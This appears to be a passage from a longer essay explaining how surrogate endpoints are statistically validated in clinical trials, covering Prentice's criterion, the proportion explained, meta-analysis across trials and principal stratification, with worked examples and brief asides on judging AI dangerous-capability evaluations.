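Under Prentice's definition, a marker is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. The treatment must therefore affect both or neither. Prentice considered also requiring the effect on the marker to show how large the effect on the true endpoint was, but decided that a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

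Prentice defined a surrogate relative to the particular treatments being compared. He wrote that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Smoking records might be a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of education programmes, but would be useless for judging a pill meant to protect people who continue to smoke. He allowed that evidence from one comparison might carry over to closely related treatments.

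The same restriction would apply to the dangerous-capability evaluations described earlier. If labs that chose to run evaluations turned out to be safer, this would not validate "the lab runs evaluations" as a marker for judging a law that requires every lab to run them, because a reluctant lab might run them and ignore the results.

### Deriving the criteria

Checking the definition directly requires already knowing the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, so Prentice derived conditions that researchers can examine in data. His conditions deal with death rates over time. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) adapts them to a yes-or-no outcome, which is easier to follow.

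Let T = 1 if the patient dies, let S be the value of the marker and let X be the treatment group. The vertical bar means "among patients with". The death rate in each group is an average over the values of the marker:

P(T = 1 | X) = Σₛ P(T = 1 | S = s, X) × P(S = s | X)

This is true of any marker. Prentice's main condition, often called the Prentice criterion, is that treatment makes no difference to the death rate among patients with the same marker value:

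P(T = 1 | S, X) = P(T = 1 | S)

The Encyclopedia of Cancer's *Prentice Criteria* (2011) describes this as a single pathway from treatment to outcome, running through the marker. If the criterion holds, the equation for the death rate becomes:

P(T = 1 | X) = Σₛ P(T = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s | X)

Now suppose the treatment does not change the marker. Then P(S = s | X) is the same in both groups, and so is the death rate. A treatment that changes the death rate must therefore also change the marker, and a large enough trial that measures the marker will detect that change.

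Someone who has just seen a drug improve a marker wants to argue in the other direction, from the marker to deaths. The Prentice criterion alone does not permit this. Tinted contact lenses change a person's eye colour, and people with the same eye colour die at the same rate with or without the lenses. The criterion holds, but the change in eye colour saves nobody. Prentice therefore also required the marker to predict the outcome:

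P(T = 1 | S) ≠ P(T = 1)

These two conditions are enough for a marker that is either present or absent. The difference in death rates between the groups then equals the difference in the share of patients with the marker, multiplied by the extra risk of death associated with it. This product is zero only if at least one of those two numbers is zero.

When a marker can take three or more values, a treatment's effects can cancel out. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) constructed an example in which the bad outcome occurs in 20% of patients with a low marker value, 50% with a middle value and 80% with a high value. The treatment moves many patients out of the middle, some to low values and some to high ones, so the shares with low, middle and high values change from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Both of Prentice's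 conditions hold and the marker changes greatly, but 56% of patients have the bad outcome in each group.

Prentice had excluded such cases with a proviso. He expected it to be usually harmless, but wrote that anyone who infers an effect on the outcome from an effect on the marker must justify it, using knowledge of how risk depends on the marker. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, complained that researchers had generally forgotten this. They believed the criterion let them infer an effect on the true endpoint from a significant effect on the marker, when it guarantees only the reverse. This is a fair objection to how people used the criterion, but Prentice's paper already contained the missing conditions.

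The full criterion is also stricter than the simple one, because it covers the death rate at every moment of the trial, given the marker's history up to then. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many markers would pass. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where the intervention group had lower blood pressure, lower cholesterol and less smoking than the control group, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to have its full effect and may never make up for the earlier damage. For example, a man who gave up smoking last year is at higher risk than a man who never smoked.

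### Breast-cancer screening

Prentice worked through one application in detail. Mammography trials that count breast-cancer deaths take many years, and his colleagues in Seattle were studying whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could replace death as the endpoint. Prentice supposed, for example, that a cancer counts as advanced if the tumour is at least 2 centimetres across and has spread to some lymph nodes.

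For the criterion to hold, screening must not change the risk of dying of breast cancer among women who have not been diagnosed with advanced cancer. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out hardly ever kill. Screening must also not change the risk among women who have had the diagnosis, which requires a narrow definition. If "advanced" included fairly small tumours, screening might catch them sooner than a woman would notice them herself, and the screened women with advanced cancer would have better prospects than the unscreened ones.

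It is not obvious that any definition satisfies both requirements. Researchers with records of advanced cancers and deaths can test each requirement separately by comparing screened and unscreened women within each category. Prentice thought they would usually need biological arguments as well. If a definition passed in a comparison of screening with no screening, he expected that it could be used to compare other mammography programmes.

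### A worked example of off-pathway harm

Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients with some marker, such as a high reading on a blood test, from 80% to 20%. Among untreated patients, 5% of those with the marker and 2% of those without it die. These numbers are invented.

| | Patients with the marker | Deaths among those with it | Deaths among those without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
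| Untreated | 80% | 5% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Treated, if the criterion holds | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Treated, with five points of off-pathway risk | 20% | 10% | 7% | 7.6% |

The overall death rate for untreated patients is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%. If the Prentice criterion holds, the same calculation for treated patients gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%, and the drug prevents about two deaths in five.

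Now suppose the drug also has an off-pathway effect that adds five percentage points to every patient's risk of death, slightly more than encainide and flecainide added in CAST. Deaths among treated patients rise to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 7% = 7.6%. The drug changes the marker exactly as before, but it now kills about three patients in every hundred.

The marker still predicts death in both groups, but a treated patient without it has a 7% chance of dying, compared with 5% for an untreated patient with it.

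In a trial with 50 patients per group, about 40 untreated and 10 treated patients would have the marker. This would be very strong evidence that the drug reduces the marker, but the trial would be too small to detect the harm reliably. That would take about 860 patients per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

A marker can correlate perfectly with the true endpoint within each treatment group and still fail the Prentice criterion. In *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003), Baker and Kramer draw a line for each group, with the marker on the horizontal axis and the true endpoint on the vertical. The criterion requires the two lines to coincide, but in the worked example they are parallel and five points apart. Even if every patient lay exactly on their own group's line, the correlations alone would not reveal the distance between the lines.

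### The proportion explained

Few markers will capture a treatment's effect completely, and one that captures most of it might still be useful. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed to estimate how much of the effect a marker accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ total effect)

The total effect is the unadjusted difference between the treatment groups. The adjusted effect is the difference that remains between treated and untreated patients with the same marker value. The proportion is 1 if the Prentice criterion holds, because no difference remains, and 0 if adjusting for the marker changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a marker given convincing evidence that the proportion exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

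In the worked example, the total effect is an increase of 3.2 percentage points, from 4.4% to 7.6%, and the adjusted effect is an increase of 5 points. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 5 ÷ 3.2, or about −0.56, although a true proportion cannot be negative. The table shows how the proportion explained changes as the off-pathway effect varies while the drug's effect on the marker stays the same.

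| Off-pathway effect on deaths | Deaths under treatment | Total effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point fewer | 1.6% | −2.8 points | 0.64 |
| None | 2.6% | −1.8 points | 1 |
| 1 point more | 3.6% | −0.8 points | 2.25 |
| 1.8 points more | 4.4% | 0 | Undefined |
| 5 points more | 7.6% | +3.2 points | −0.56 |

The drug's effect through the marker is always a reduction of 1.8 points, and the proportion explained is that reduction divided by the total effect. This proportion is a true share only when the drug has no other effects or when its other effects also reduce deaths. The most worrying row has a proportion of 2.25. In that row, a side effect cancels more than half of the drug's benefit through the marker, yet the marker would easily pass a threshold of 0.75.

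The proportion explained also depends on how one measures the effect. Freedman and colleagues point out that the same data can give a proportion of 0.5 on the commonly used log-odds scale and 0.73 on the excess-odds scale. They admit that the choice between scales is often somewhat arbitrary. In the worked example, the log-odds scale gives values from about −0.3 to −1.2, depending on whether one looks at patients with or without the marker.

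### Failing to find a remaining effect

Freedman and colleagues tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug (P = 0.03). When the researchers adjusted for each man's cholesterol after one year, the drug's estimated effect fell by half, so the proportion explained was 0.50. The remaining effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.3).

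The researchers found no clear effect of the drug beyond its effect on cholesterol, but this did not establish that cholesterol met Prentice's criterion. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion explained ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so the data were compatible with cholesterol accounting for the whole benefit or for hardly any of it. Freedman and colleagues called the result encouraging but conceded that the interval was too wide to be useful. They wrote that a non-significant remaining effect shows only that the data are "not inconsistent" with the criterion.

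The worked example shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. Suppose the drug adds one percentage point of off-pathway risk, and researchers count deaths among 1,000 patients in each group. When they compare treated and untreated patients with the same marker status, they have about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, they would need about 7,600 patients per group. If the drug had no side effect, they could measure its benefit directly with about 1,600. Showing that a marker is adequate can therefore take a much larger trial than measuring the drug's benefit directly.

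Freedman and colleagues note that a surrogate can also appear to fail the criterion when it actually meets it. A single blood test is an imperfect measure of a man's cholesterol over seven years, so adjusting for it removes too little of the drug's effect, and some effect would appear to remain.

Because it is hard to prove that no treatment effect remains after accounting for the marker, they proposed estimating the proportion of the effect that the marker explains. Reporting a confidence interval with the estimate would at least show when evidence was lacking. For the estimate to be reasonably precise, though, the treatment effect must be at least four times its standard error, the usual measure of random error. Cholestyramine's effect was about twice its standard error, and reaching four times would have taken some 13,000 men. Even then, if a marker explained the whole effect, the researchers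 would have about a 92% chance of showing that it explained at least half, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters.

Freedman and colleagues noted that observational studies of exposures more often find effects as large as this, and thought these studies offered the best opportunities for validating markers. But Prentice had pointed out that a marker is valid only for the treatments compared, so a marker that captures the harm of a bad diet may not capture the effects of a drug.

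Buyse and Molenberghs make the more basic objection that hardly anyone needs a surrogate for a treatment once a trial has shown such a large effect on the true endpoint. Researchers may still want the marker for the next treatment, but Buyse and Molenberghs doubt that it will hold for one that works in a different way.

### Can a surrogate be more informative than deaths?

Begg and Leung (2000), in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, went further and blamed the Prentice criterion itself. They were responding to a 1996 proposal by Day and Duffy for a trial of different breast-screening schedules. Researchers would record each tumour's features at diagnosis and use older data to calculate the woman's chance of dying, instead of waiting for deaths to occur. Day and Duffy assumed that the Prentice criterion held and found that their method would provide nearly three times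 as much information about the effect on mortality as a trial that observed the deaths.

Begg and Leung accepted that this was technically correct, but thought the strategy behind it must be flawed, because a surrogate should not be more informative than the endpoint it replaces. The calculation also implied, strangely, that a marker that predicted death perfectly would give the least precise estimate.

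Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005), in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, replied that Day and Duffy's comparison was uneven because it assumed the Prentice criterion when estimating from tumour features but not when estimating from deaths. If both estimates assume the criterion, or neither does, and the older trial is the same size as the new one, the tumour-feature estimate loses its advantage. Begg and Leung had derived similar paradoxes by treating the relationship between marker and outcome as known exactly. Those also disappear once one allows for the error in estimating that relationship.

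Suppose that researchers in the worked example are sure that 5% of patients with the marker die and 2% of those without it, whatever the treatment. Whether a particular patient then dies is a matter of chance, and recording it only adds noise. Leaving out that noise lets them estimate the drug's effect on deaths with fewer than ten patients per group, compared with about 1,600 if they count deaths. But if the drug also adds five percentage points of risk through a pathway that bypasses the marker, they will still calculate a reduction of 1.8 points, and their estimate will look extremely precise.

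Baker and colleagues are right that the mathematics contains no paradox. Begg and Leung still had good reason to be suspicious, because the extra precision comes from an assumption that no one can check in a trial without deaths.

Baker and colleagues also point out that, contrary to a common belief, researchers can use a marker that doesn't meet the Prentice criterion. They need the criterion if they want to replace a test of the treatment's effect on deaths with a test of its effect on the marker. To predict the effect on deaths, they only need to know how the marker relates to death in each treatment group, even if the relationships differ. For example, if 20% of treated patients have the marker, and 10% of those with it and 7% of those without it die, the overall death rate is 7.6%. For a new drug, however, nobody knows these death rates until patients taking it have died. Baker and colleagues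 acknowledge that a marker also can't predict side effects that occur after it has been measured.

### The limits of a single trial

*A perspective on surrogate endpoints in controlled clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues) argues that one trial can't confirm Prentice's definition. The definition requires treatment effects on the marker and on the true endpoint to occur together, and researchers would have to see this in many trials. *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) adds that all single-trial methods rest on strong assumptions that can't be verified.

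The Prentice criterion compares treated and untreated patients with the same marker value, which assumes that these patients are otherwise similar. Random assignment only makes the whole groups comparable. In the worked example, the treated patients who still have the marker are the 20% in whom the drug failed to remove it, and they may have been sicker from the start than the 80% of untreated patients who have it. If so, this initial difference in health could create the appearance of an off-pathway effect or hide a real one.

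Buyse and Molenberghs wanted to replace the proportion explained with two measures, and tried them on a trial of interferon alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, which gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the marker was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful. After a year, 54% of the patients taking it had lost at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo.

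Buyse and Molenberghs's measure of individual-level association, which is how well the marker predicts the outcome from one person to the next, was high and fairly precise. Within a treatment group, the odds of losing three lines by one year were 18.5 times as high for patients who had lost two lines by six months (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). The proportion explained was surprisingly low at 0.45, with a confidence interval of −0.30 to 4.35. They calculated that ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed this interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

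The other new measure was the relative effect, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the marker. Researchers would multiply a new treatment's effect on the marker by this number to predict its effect on the true endpoint. In the eye trial it was 0.94, which suggests that the effect on sight loss at one year was almost as large as the effect at six months. But the interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the one-year effect could have been anywhere from a fifth of the six-month effect to about three times it.

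Prentice later described his criteria mainly as a warning. In a comment on Begg and Leung that Alonso and colleagues quote, he wrote that he had wanted to stress that an early marker conveys direct information about a treatment's effect on a later outcome "only in very special circumstances". He had not meant to encourage anyone to adopt the criteria in a particular setting.

More patients would make the estimate of the relative effect more precise, but even a large trial gives only one pair of treatment effects, one on the surrogate and one on the true endpoint. Predicting from that pair assumes that other treatments lie on a straight line from zero through that one point. Buyse and Molenberghs concluded that testing this assumption would require data from enough independent trials.

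## Validating a marker across many trials, 1997–2026

Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describes prediction from a single trial as "regression through the origin, based on one point!" With twenty trials, a researcher can plot each treatment effect on the marker against the effect on the clinical outcome and see whether the points lie near a line.

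Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, had another reason to use many trials. The best evidence against a marker is a trial in which the drug clearly changes the marker but clearly has no effect on patients' outcomes. The proportion explained is useless for such a trial because the drug's total effect on the outcome is close to zero. On a graph with one point per trial, the result is easy to see because that trial's point lies far from the line.

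### Each trial as one data point

Daniels and Hughes start with two numbers from each trial: aᵢ, the treatment's effect on the marker in trial i, and bᵢ, its effect on the true endpoint. They then fit a line:

bᵢ = c + m × aᵢ + eᵢ

If the marker is useful, the slope m is not zero, so trials with larger effects on the marker tend to have larger effects on the outcome. The intercept c should be zero. If it isn't, treatments that don't change the marker still change the outcome on average, which suggests an off-pathway effect. The last term, eᵢ, is the distance of trial i from the line, and predictions are better when these distances are small. Because trials only estimate treatment effects, Daniels and Hughes also allow for random error in the estimated effects on both the marker and the outcome.

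They tested the method on the CD4 count, using 24 treatment comparisons from 15 HIV trials. The marker was the change in the count over six months, and the true endpoint was AIDS or death within two years. They measured the effect on the endpoint with a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which treated patients reach it divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 means the rate was lower with the treatment. For every 10 cells per cubic millimetre that a treatment added to the average count, the rate of AIDS or death fell by about 9%.

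To check the line, they left out each comparison in turn, fitted the line to the rest and predicted the missing result. All 24 results fell inside their 95% prediction intervals. This is weaker support than it sounds, because 23 of the intervals were also consistent with no effect.

Fleming and DeMets had found that the CD4 count predicted clinical outcomes hardly better than chance in similar trials. But they considered only whether the count had improved significantly, while Daniels and Hughes used the size of the improvement. In a trial of typical precision, a treatment had to add 30 to 40 cells before a clinical benefit was reasonably certain, and only 8 of the 24 comparisons showed a gain of at least 30. A smaller improvement can easily be statistically significant and still predict the outcome poorly. Daniels and Hughes also used only trials from one American research network, so their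 data do not include the Concorde trial, where the CD4 count had been misleading.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed a similar method that separates two questions: whether the marker predicts how a patient will do, and whether it predicts how well a treatment works. They first estimate aᵢ and bᵢ in every trial from the records of individual patients. In its simplest form, the trial-level R-squared is the squared correlation between the two sets of true effects:

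R²(trial) = Cov(a, b)² ÷ [Var(a) × Var(b)]

This is the usual measure of trial-level association, which is how well an intervention's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. It gives the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the marker account for. It ranges from 0, where knowing an intervention's effect on the marker does not help predict its effect on the outcome, to 1, where every trial lies exactly on the fitted line.

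The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between marker and outcome among patients, after adjusting for differences between trials and between treatment groups. Alonso and colleagues point out that a result at the individual level implies nothing about the trial level, and that a marker can be poor for individuals but promising for trials. For example, a blood test might be too erratic to help one patient, while its average over a thousand patients closely follows the benefit of treatment.

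Buyse and Molenberghs's team tried the method on four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, using the time until the cancer progressed as the marker. Four trials gave too few data points, so they split the two larger ones by hospital, which gave 50 points, some with as few as two patients. The R-squared was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival, although it would shorten trials only modestly because most patients died within a year of progressing. But all four trials had compared the same two drug combinations, which differed only in whether they included doxorubicin, so all 50 points came from a single treatment comparison.

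They also reanalysed the trial of interferon alpha for failing eyesight, which had been inconclusive when they analysed it as a single trial. This time they used 36 hospitals as data points and found a trial-level R-squared of 0.69, which they judged too low for sight at six months to replace sight at one year. Alonso and colleagues analysed the same trial but recorded only whether each patient had lost a set number of lines on the eye chart. Their trial-level R-squared was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.61.

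### The surrogate threshold effect

According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Gail and colleagues objected that perfect prediction requires a trial-level R-squared of 1, which no marker reaches in practice, and that nobody knows what lower value is good enough. Below 1, some uncertainty about the true endpoint remains however many patients the new trial enrols. In a trial that counts deaths, researchers can keep reducing the error by enrolling more people.

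Molenberghs gives the variance that remains even with unlimited data as (1 − R²) × Var(b). Suppose treatment effects on death, measured as the natural log of the hazard ratio, have a standard deviation of 0.2 across trials, and R² is 0.75. The remaining standard deviation is 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1, so a 95% prediction interval extends about 0.20 on either side of the prediction.

Burzykowski and Buyse responded to Gail's objections by proposing the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint. For an invented example, take a group of cancer drugs with progression-free survival as the marker, meaning the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Past trials give this line:

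ln(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.6 × ln(hazard ratio for the marker), plus or minus 0.20

A researcher can predict a survival benefit only if the whole interval lies below zero, the logarithm of a hazard ratio of 1. That requires 0.02 + 0.6x + 0.20 < 0, where x is the logarithm of the marker's hazard ratio. So x must be below −0.367, which means the marker's hazard ratio must be below about 0.69.

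| Hazard ratio for the marker | Predicted hazard ratio for death | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 to 1.09 |
| 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.92 |

A drug that reduces the rate of progression or death by 20% may have a highly significant effect on the marker, but the rate would have to fall by at least 31% before anyone could predict that the drug prolongs life.

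Even this assumes that the new trial measures its effect on the marker without error. Molenberghs defines a separate, stricter threshold for a new trial of limited size. If 200 patients in the new trial progress or die, about half in each group, the interval widens to plus or minus 0.26 and the threshold falls to about 0.63.

Germany's health technology assessment institute, IQWiG, uses both measures. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, it accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of the correlation between treatment effects is above 0.85 (an R-squared of 0.72), provided the studies are reliable. It draws no conclusion from the marker if the upper limit is below 0.7. In cases between these two, it applies the surrogate threshold effect.

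### Successes and failures in cancer

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, is a successful surrogate for survival in colon cancer after surgery. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 trials with 20,898 patients and list similar successes in stomach cancer, melanoma and HER2-positive breast cancer. The table gives trial-level results for several cancers, including HER2-positive breast cancer.

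| Cancer | Marker | True endpoint | Trials | Trial-level R-squared (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer | Disease-free survival | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Early breast cancer | Complete tumour response | Event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Progression-free survival | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
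| Advanced colorectal cancer, newer trials | Progression-free survival | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

Disease-free survival has a built-in advantage over a blood test, because every death counts towards both the marker and the true endpoint. Even so, the result for HER2-positive breast cancer is less secure than 0.85 suggests. The researchers left out one outlying trial. The lower limit of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, so one of the best-supported surrogates in cancer would narrowly miss IQWiG's standard for outright acceptance.

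Complete tumour response failed as a surrogate endpoint in early breast cancer. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and their response is complete if the tissue removed contains no invasive cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later progression, recurrence or death of those without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But the drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably reduce that rate more.

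Buyse and colleagues suggest that, besides the milder disease of some patients, doctors' reactions to the marker may be responsible. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who did not respond completely, patients on the weaker drug will receive it more often, and the difference in outcomes between the drugs will shrink. This could hide the benefit even if complete response were a perfect surrogate.

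The trials may also have been too small to reveal a real relationship. If 30% of patients without a complete response have a recurrence or die within five years, a hazard ratio of 0.44 implies that about 14.5% of those with a complete response do. If a drug then raises the share of complete responses from 20% to 30%, and those responses cause the better outcome, the overall rate of recurrence or death falls only from 26.9% to 25.4%. Detecting that difference would take about 12,600 patients per group, more than all 12 trials enrolled combined. The R-squared of 0.03 is therefore a good reason not to predict long-term benefit from complete response, but only weak evidence that complete response doesn't benefit patients.

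Progression-free survival failed as a surrogate for overall survival in most of the advanced solid tumours that researchers have studied with patient-level data. Colorectal cancer seemed to be an exception in the older trials, when patients whose cancer progressed had few options beyond more fluorouracil-based treatment. In the newer trials, the R-squared was less than half as high. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may have weakened the relationship, because a patient whose first drug failed early could now live for a long time on the next one. A marker can therefore stop predicting survival when later treatments improve, even if the drug being tested and the disease stay the same.

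### Data requirements and false relationships

Researchers need many trials that measured both the marker and the true endpoint, preferably with access to every patient's records. The treatments must also differ in how well they work, because if every drug has the same effect, all the true effects fall on the same point and researchers cannot fit a line relating the two. Similar results are welcome in an ordinary meta-analysis, which combines trials into one estimate, but they are useless here. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues in 2000, the standard fitting procedure produced an answer in 44% of runs with ten trials whose effects varied little, compared with 98% of runs with fifty.

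Fitting an ordinary line to the estimated effects can be much worse than having no answer. Long, Roy and colleagues simulated sets of ten screening trials, with 20,000 people in each group, in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (2026). Screening had no effect on either late-stage cancers or deaths, so the trials contained no information about whether late-stage cancers could stand in for deaths. The line still showed a statistically significant relationship in 94 of 100 repetitions.

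This happens because most of the deaths come from late-stage cancers. If one group has fewer late-stage cancers by chance, it will usually have fewer deaths too. When ten trials with such chance differences are plotted together, they form a convincing line, but it reflects only the individual-level association. Long and colleagues also simulated trials whose true effects varied but were unrelated. The error then occurred less often, in 17% of repetitions with 20,000 people per group and 7% with 100,000, compared with the 5% that researchers normally accept.

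An earlier analysis of ovarian-cancer screening ignored these random errors and concluded that late-stage cancers might be a suitable substitute for deaths as an endpoint. Long and colleagues reanalyzed the ovarian trials and found that they provide little evidence for or against this.

Daniels and Hughes had allowed for random error in 1997. Buyse and Molenberghs's team had also done so in one of their ovarian-cancer analyses. The estimated R-squared hardly changed, at 0.95, but its standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098. Even the better methods have not been fully tested. In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) note that nobody had run a comprehensive simulation of how the estimates behave when the marker is a yes-or-no result and the true endpoint is a survival time.

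Nobody can draw such a graph for AI catastrophe, but the method could test links higher in the chain of claims about dangerous-capability evaluations. If funders ran a dozen grant lotteries like the one described earlier, they could check whether the lotteries that most increased the number of evaluations also most increased the number of delayed releases. The lotteries would need to be large, or chance could produce the same kind of false line. Few fields run enough experiments for this, but software companies do, because they constantly test changes to their products.

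### Can a relationship carry over to a new class of drug?

Most companies want a surrogate for a new drug, but Buyse and colleagues warn in their 2022 review that the relationship seen in earlier trials between the surrogate and the final outcome may not apply to a drug with a new mechanism. More trials of the old drugs do not solve this problem. The large statin trials had established that lowering LDL cholesterol went with fewer deaths, but torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol and increased deaths.

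The HIV data of Daniels and Hughes contain a small test of the same kind. Nearly all their trials compared nucleoside analogues, the class that includes zidovudine, but one tested adding nevirapine, which belongs to another class. Daniels and Hughes predicted a hazard ratio of about 0.79 from nevirapine's effect on the CD4 count, but the observed value was 1.23. Relative to its expected error, this was the largest miss among the 24 comparisons, although chance could easily explain it.

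Researchers can test a relationship more deliberately by setting aside trials of newer drugs to check it against. A presentation published by EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, describes such a design for advanced colorectal cancer. The researchers estimated the relationship from ten older trials based on fluorouracil and checked it against three that added irinotecan or oxaliplatin. Three trials can reveal a large error, but they can't show that the relationship is equally strong for the new drugs. The researchers also had to wait for deaths in those three trials, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary.

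Another approach is to model the differences between drug classes. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) presents a method that treats the classes as related but not identical, so the estimate for a class with few trials also uses data from the others. This is a compromise between fitting one line to all drugs, which hides differences between classes, and fitting a separate line to each class, which leaves too few trials per line.

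For a drug class with no trials, the prediction depends on how much the lines differ from class to class. In the invented cancer example, the slope was 0.6 and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.69. If the slope varies between classes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold for a drug from an untested class falls to about 0.61, which a very good drug might reach. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and the drug would have to cut the rate of progression or death by 93% before anyone could predict a survival benefit.

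The number of drug classes therefore matters more than the number of trials. Fifty trials of one class provide no estimate of the variation between classes, and trials of three or four classes provide only a rough one. Even a precise estimate of past variation would not protect patients from a new drug with a side effect unlike any seen before.

### Learning a surrogate from past data

Most of this work starts with a marker that doctors have already proposed. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) instead search for a formula that combines several markers into a single score, which researchers could analyse as if it were the true endpoint. They choose the formula before the new trial begins, using one past dataset of treatments and markers, perhaps from a mid-stage trial of the new drug, and another of markers and final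 outcomes, perhaps from earlier patients' health records.

They point out that matching the average effect of a treatment on the outcome is too easy, because almost any marker that the treatment changes will match it when multiplied by the right number. They therefore look for a score that also matches the estimated effect among different kinds of patients, such as the old and the young. In simulated and real experimental data, one of their two methods predicted the effect on the true outcome better than established methods.

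This approach doesn't require a collection of earlier trials that followed patients to the final outcome, but it relies on strong assumptions instead. The researchers must have recorded every characteristic that influences both the choice of treatment and the results. The relationships in the old data must also hold in the new trial. As in Prentice's criterion, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the recorded markers. Margueritte and colleagues acknowledge that an off-pathway effect can make an ideal score impossible to find. Earlier patients' health records can't reveal such an effect because none of those patients took the new drug.

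## How a good marker can point the wrong way, 2002–2026

Prentice's criterion and the proportion explained both compare treated and untreated patients with the same marker value, even though the treatment affects which patients have that value. In *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, Frangakis and Rubin (2002) argued that such comparisons do not measure causal effects, and that a marker could satisfy any definition of a surrogate then in use without showing how the treatment affected the outcome.

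### Comparing patients by how their marker would respond

The earlier worked example can illustrate the objection. In it, 80% of untreated patients had a high reading on a blood test, and 5% of them died, compared with 2% of the rest. Now suppose that these patients are of three kinds, which doctors can't tell apart, and that two drugs lower the reading in the same 60% of patients.

| Blood-test reading | Share of patients | Deaths untreated | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B |
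|---|---|---|---|---|
| High with or without the drug | 20% | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| High without the drug, normal with it | 60% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Normal with or without the drug | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All patients | 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Drug A has no effect on anyone's risk of death, but a researcher who compares patients with the same reading will think it is dangerous. Among patients with a high reading, 11% of treated patients die, compared with 5% of untreated patients, because the only treated patients who still have a high reading are the sickest ones. Among patients with a normal reading, the figures are 2.75% and 2%. The researcher would wrongly conclude both that drug A harms patients in some other way and that lowering their readings makes up for the harm.

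Drug B meets the Prentice criterion exactly, because 5% of patients with a high reading and 2% of those with a normal reading die whether or not they take it. But two thirds of the lives it saves are among patients whose reading it didn't change (first row). A drug that lowered readings just as much but did nothing for those patients would save only a third as many lives.

Frangakis and Rubin proposed comparing treated and untreated patients within each row, a method they called principal stratification. A patient's row depends on what the reading would be with the drug and without it, so taking the drug can't move anyone to a different row, just as it can't change anyone's age. Random assignment therefore makes the treated and untreated patients in a row comparable, and the difference in their death rates is a causal effect. Wolfson and Henn explain that, for a good surrogate, treatment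 should have little or no effect on the outcome in rows where the marker stays the same, and some effect where it changes. The blood test fails this standard for drug B. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, built on the idea by measuring how well a treatment's effects on the marker predict its effects on the clinical outcome.

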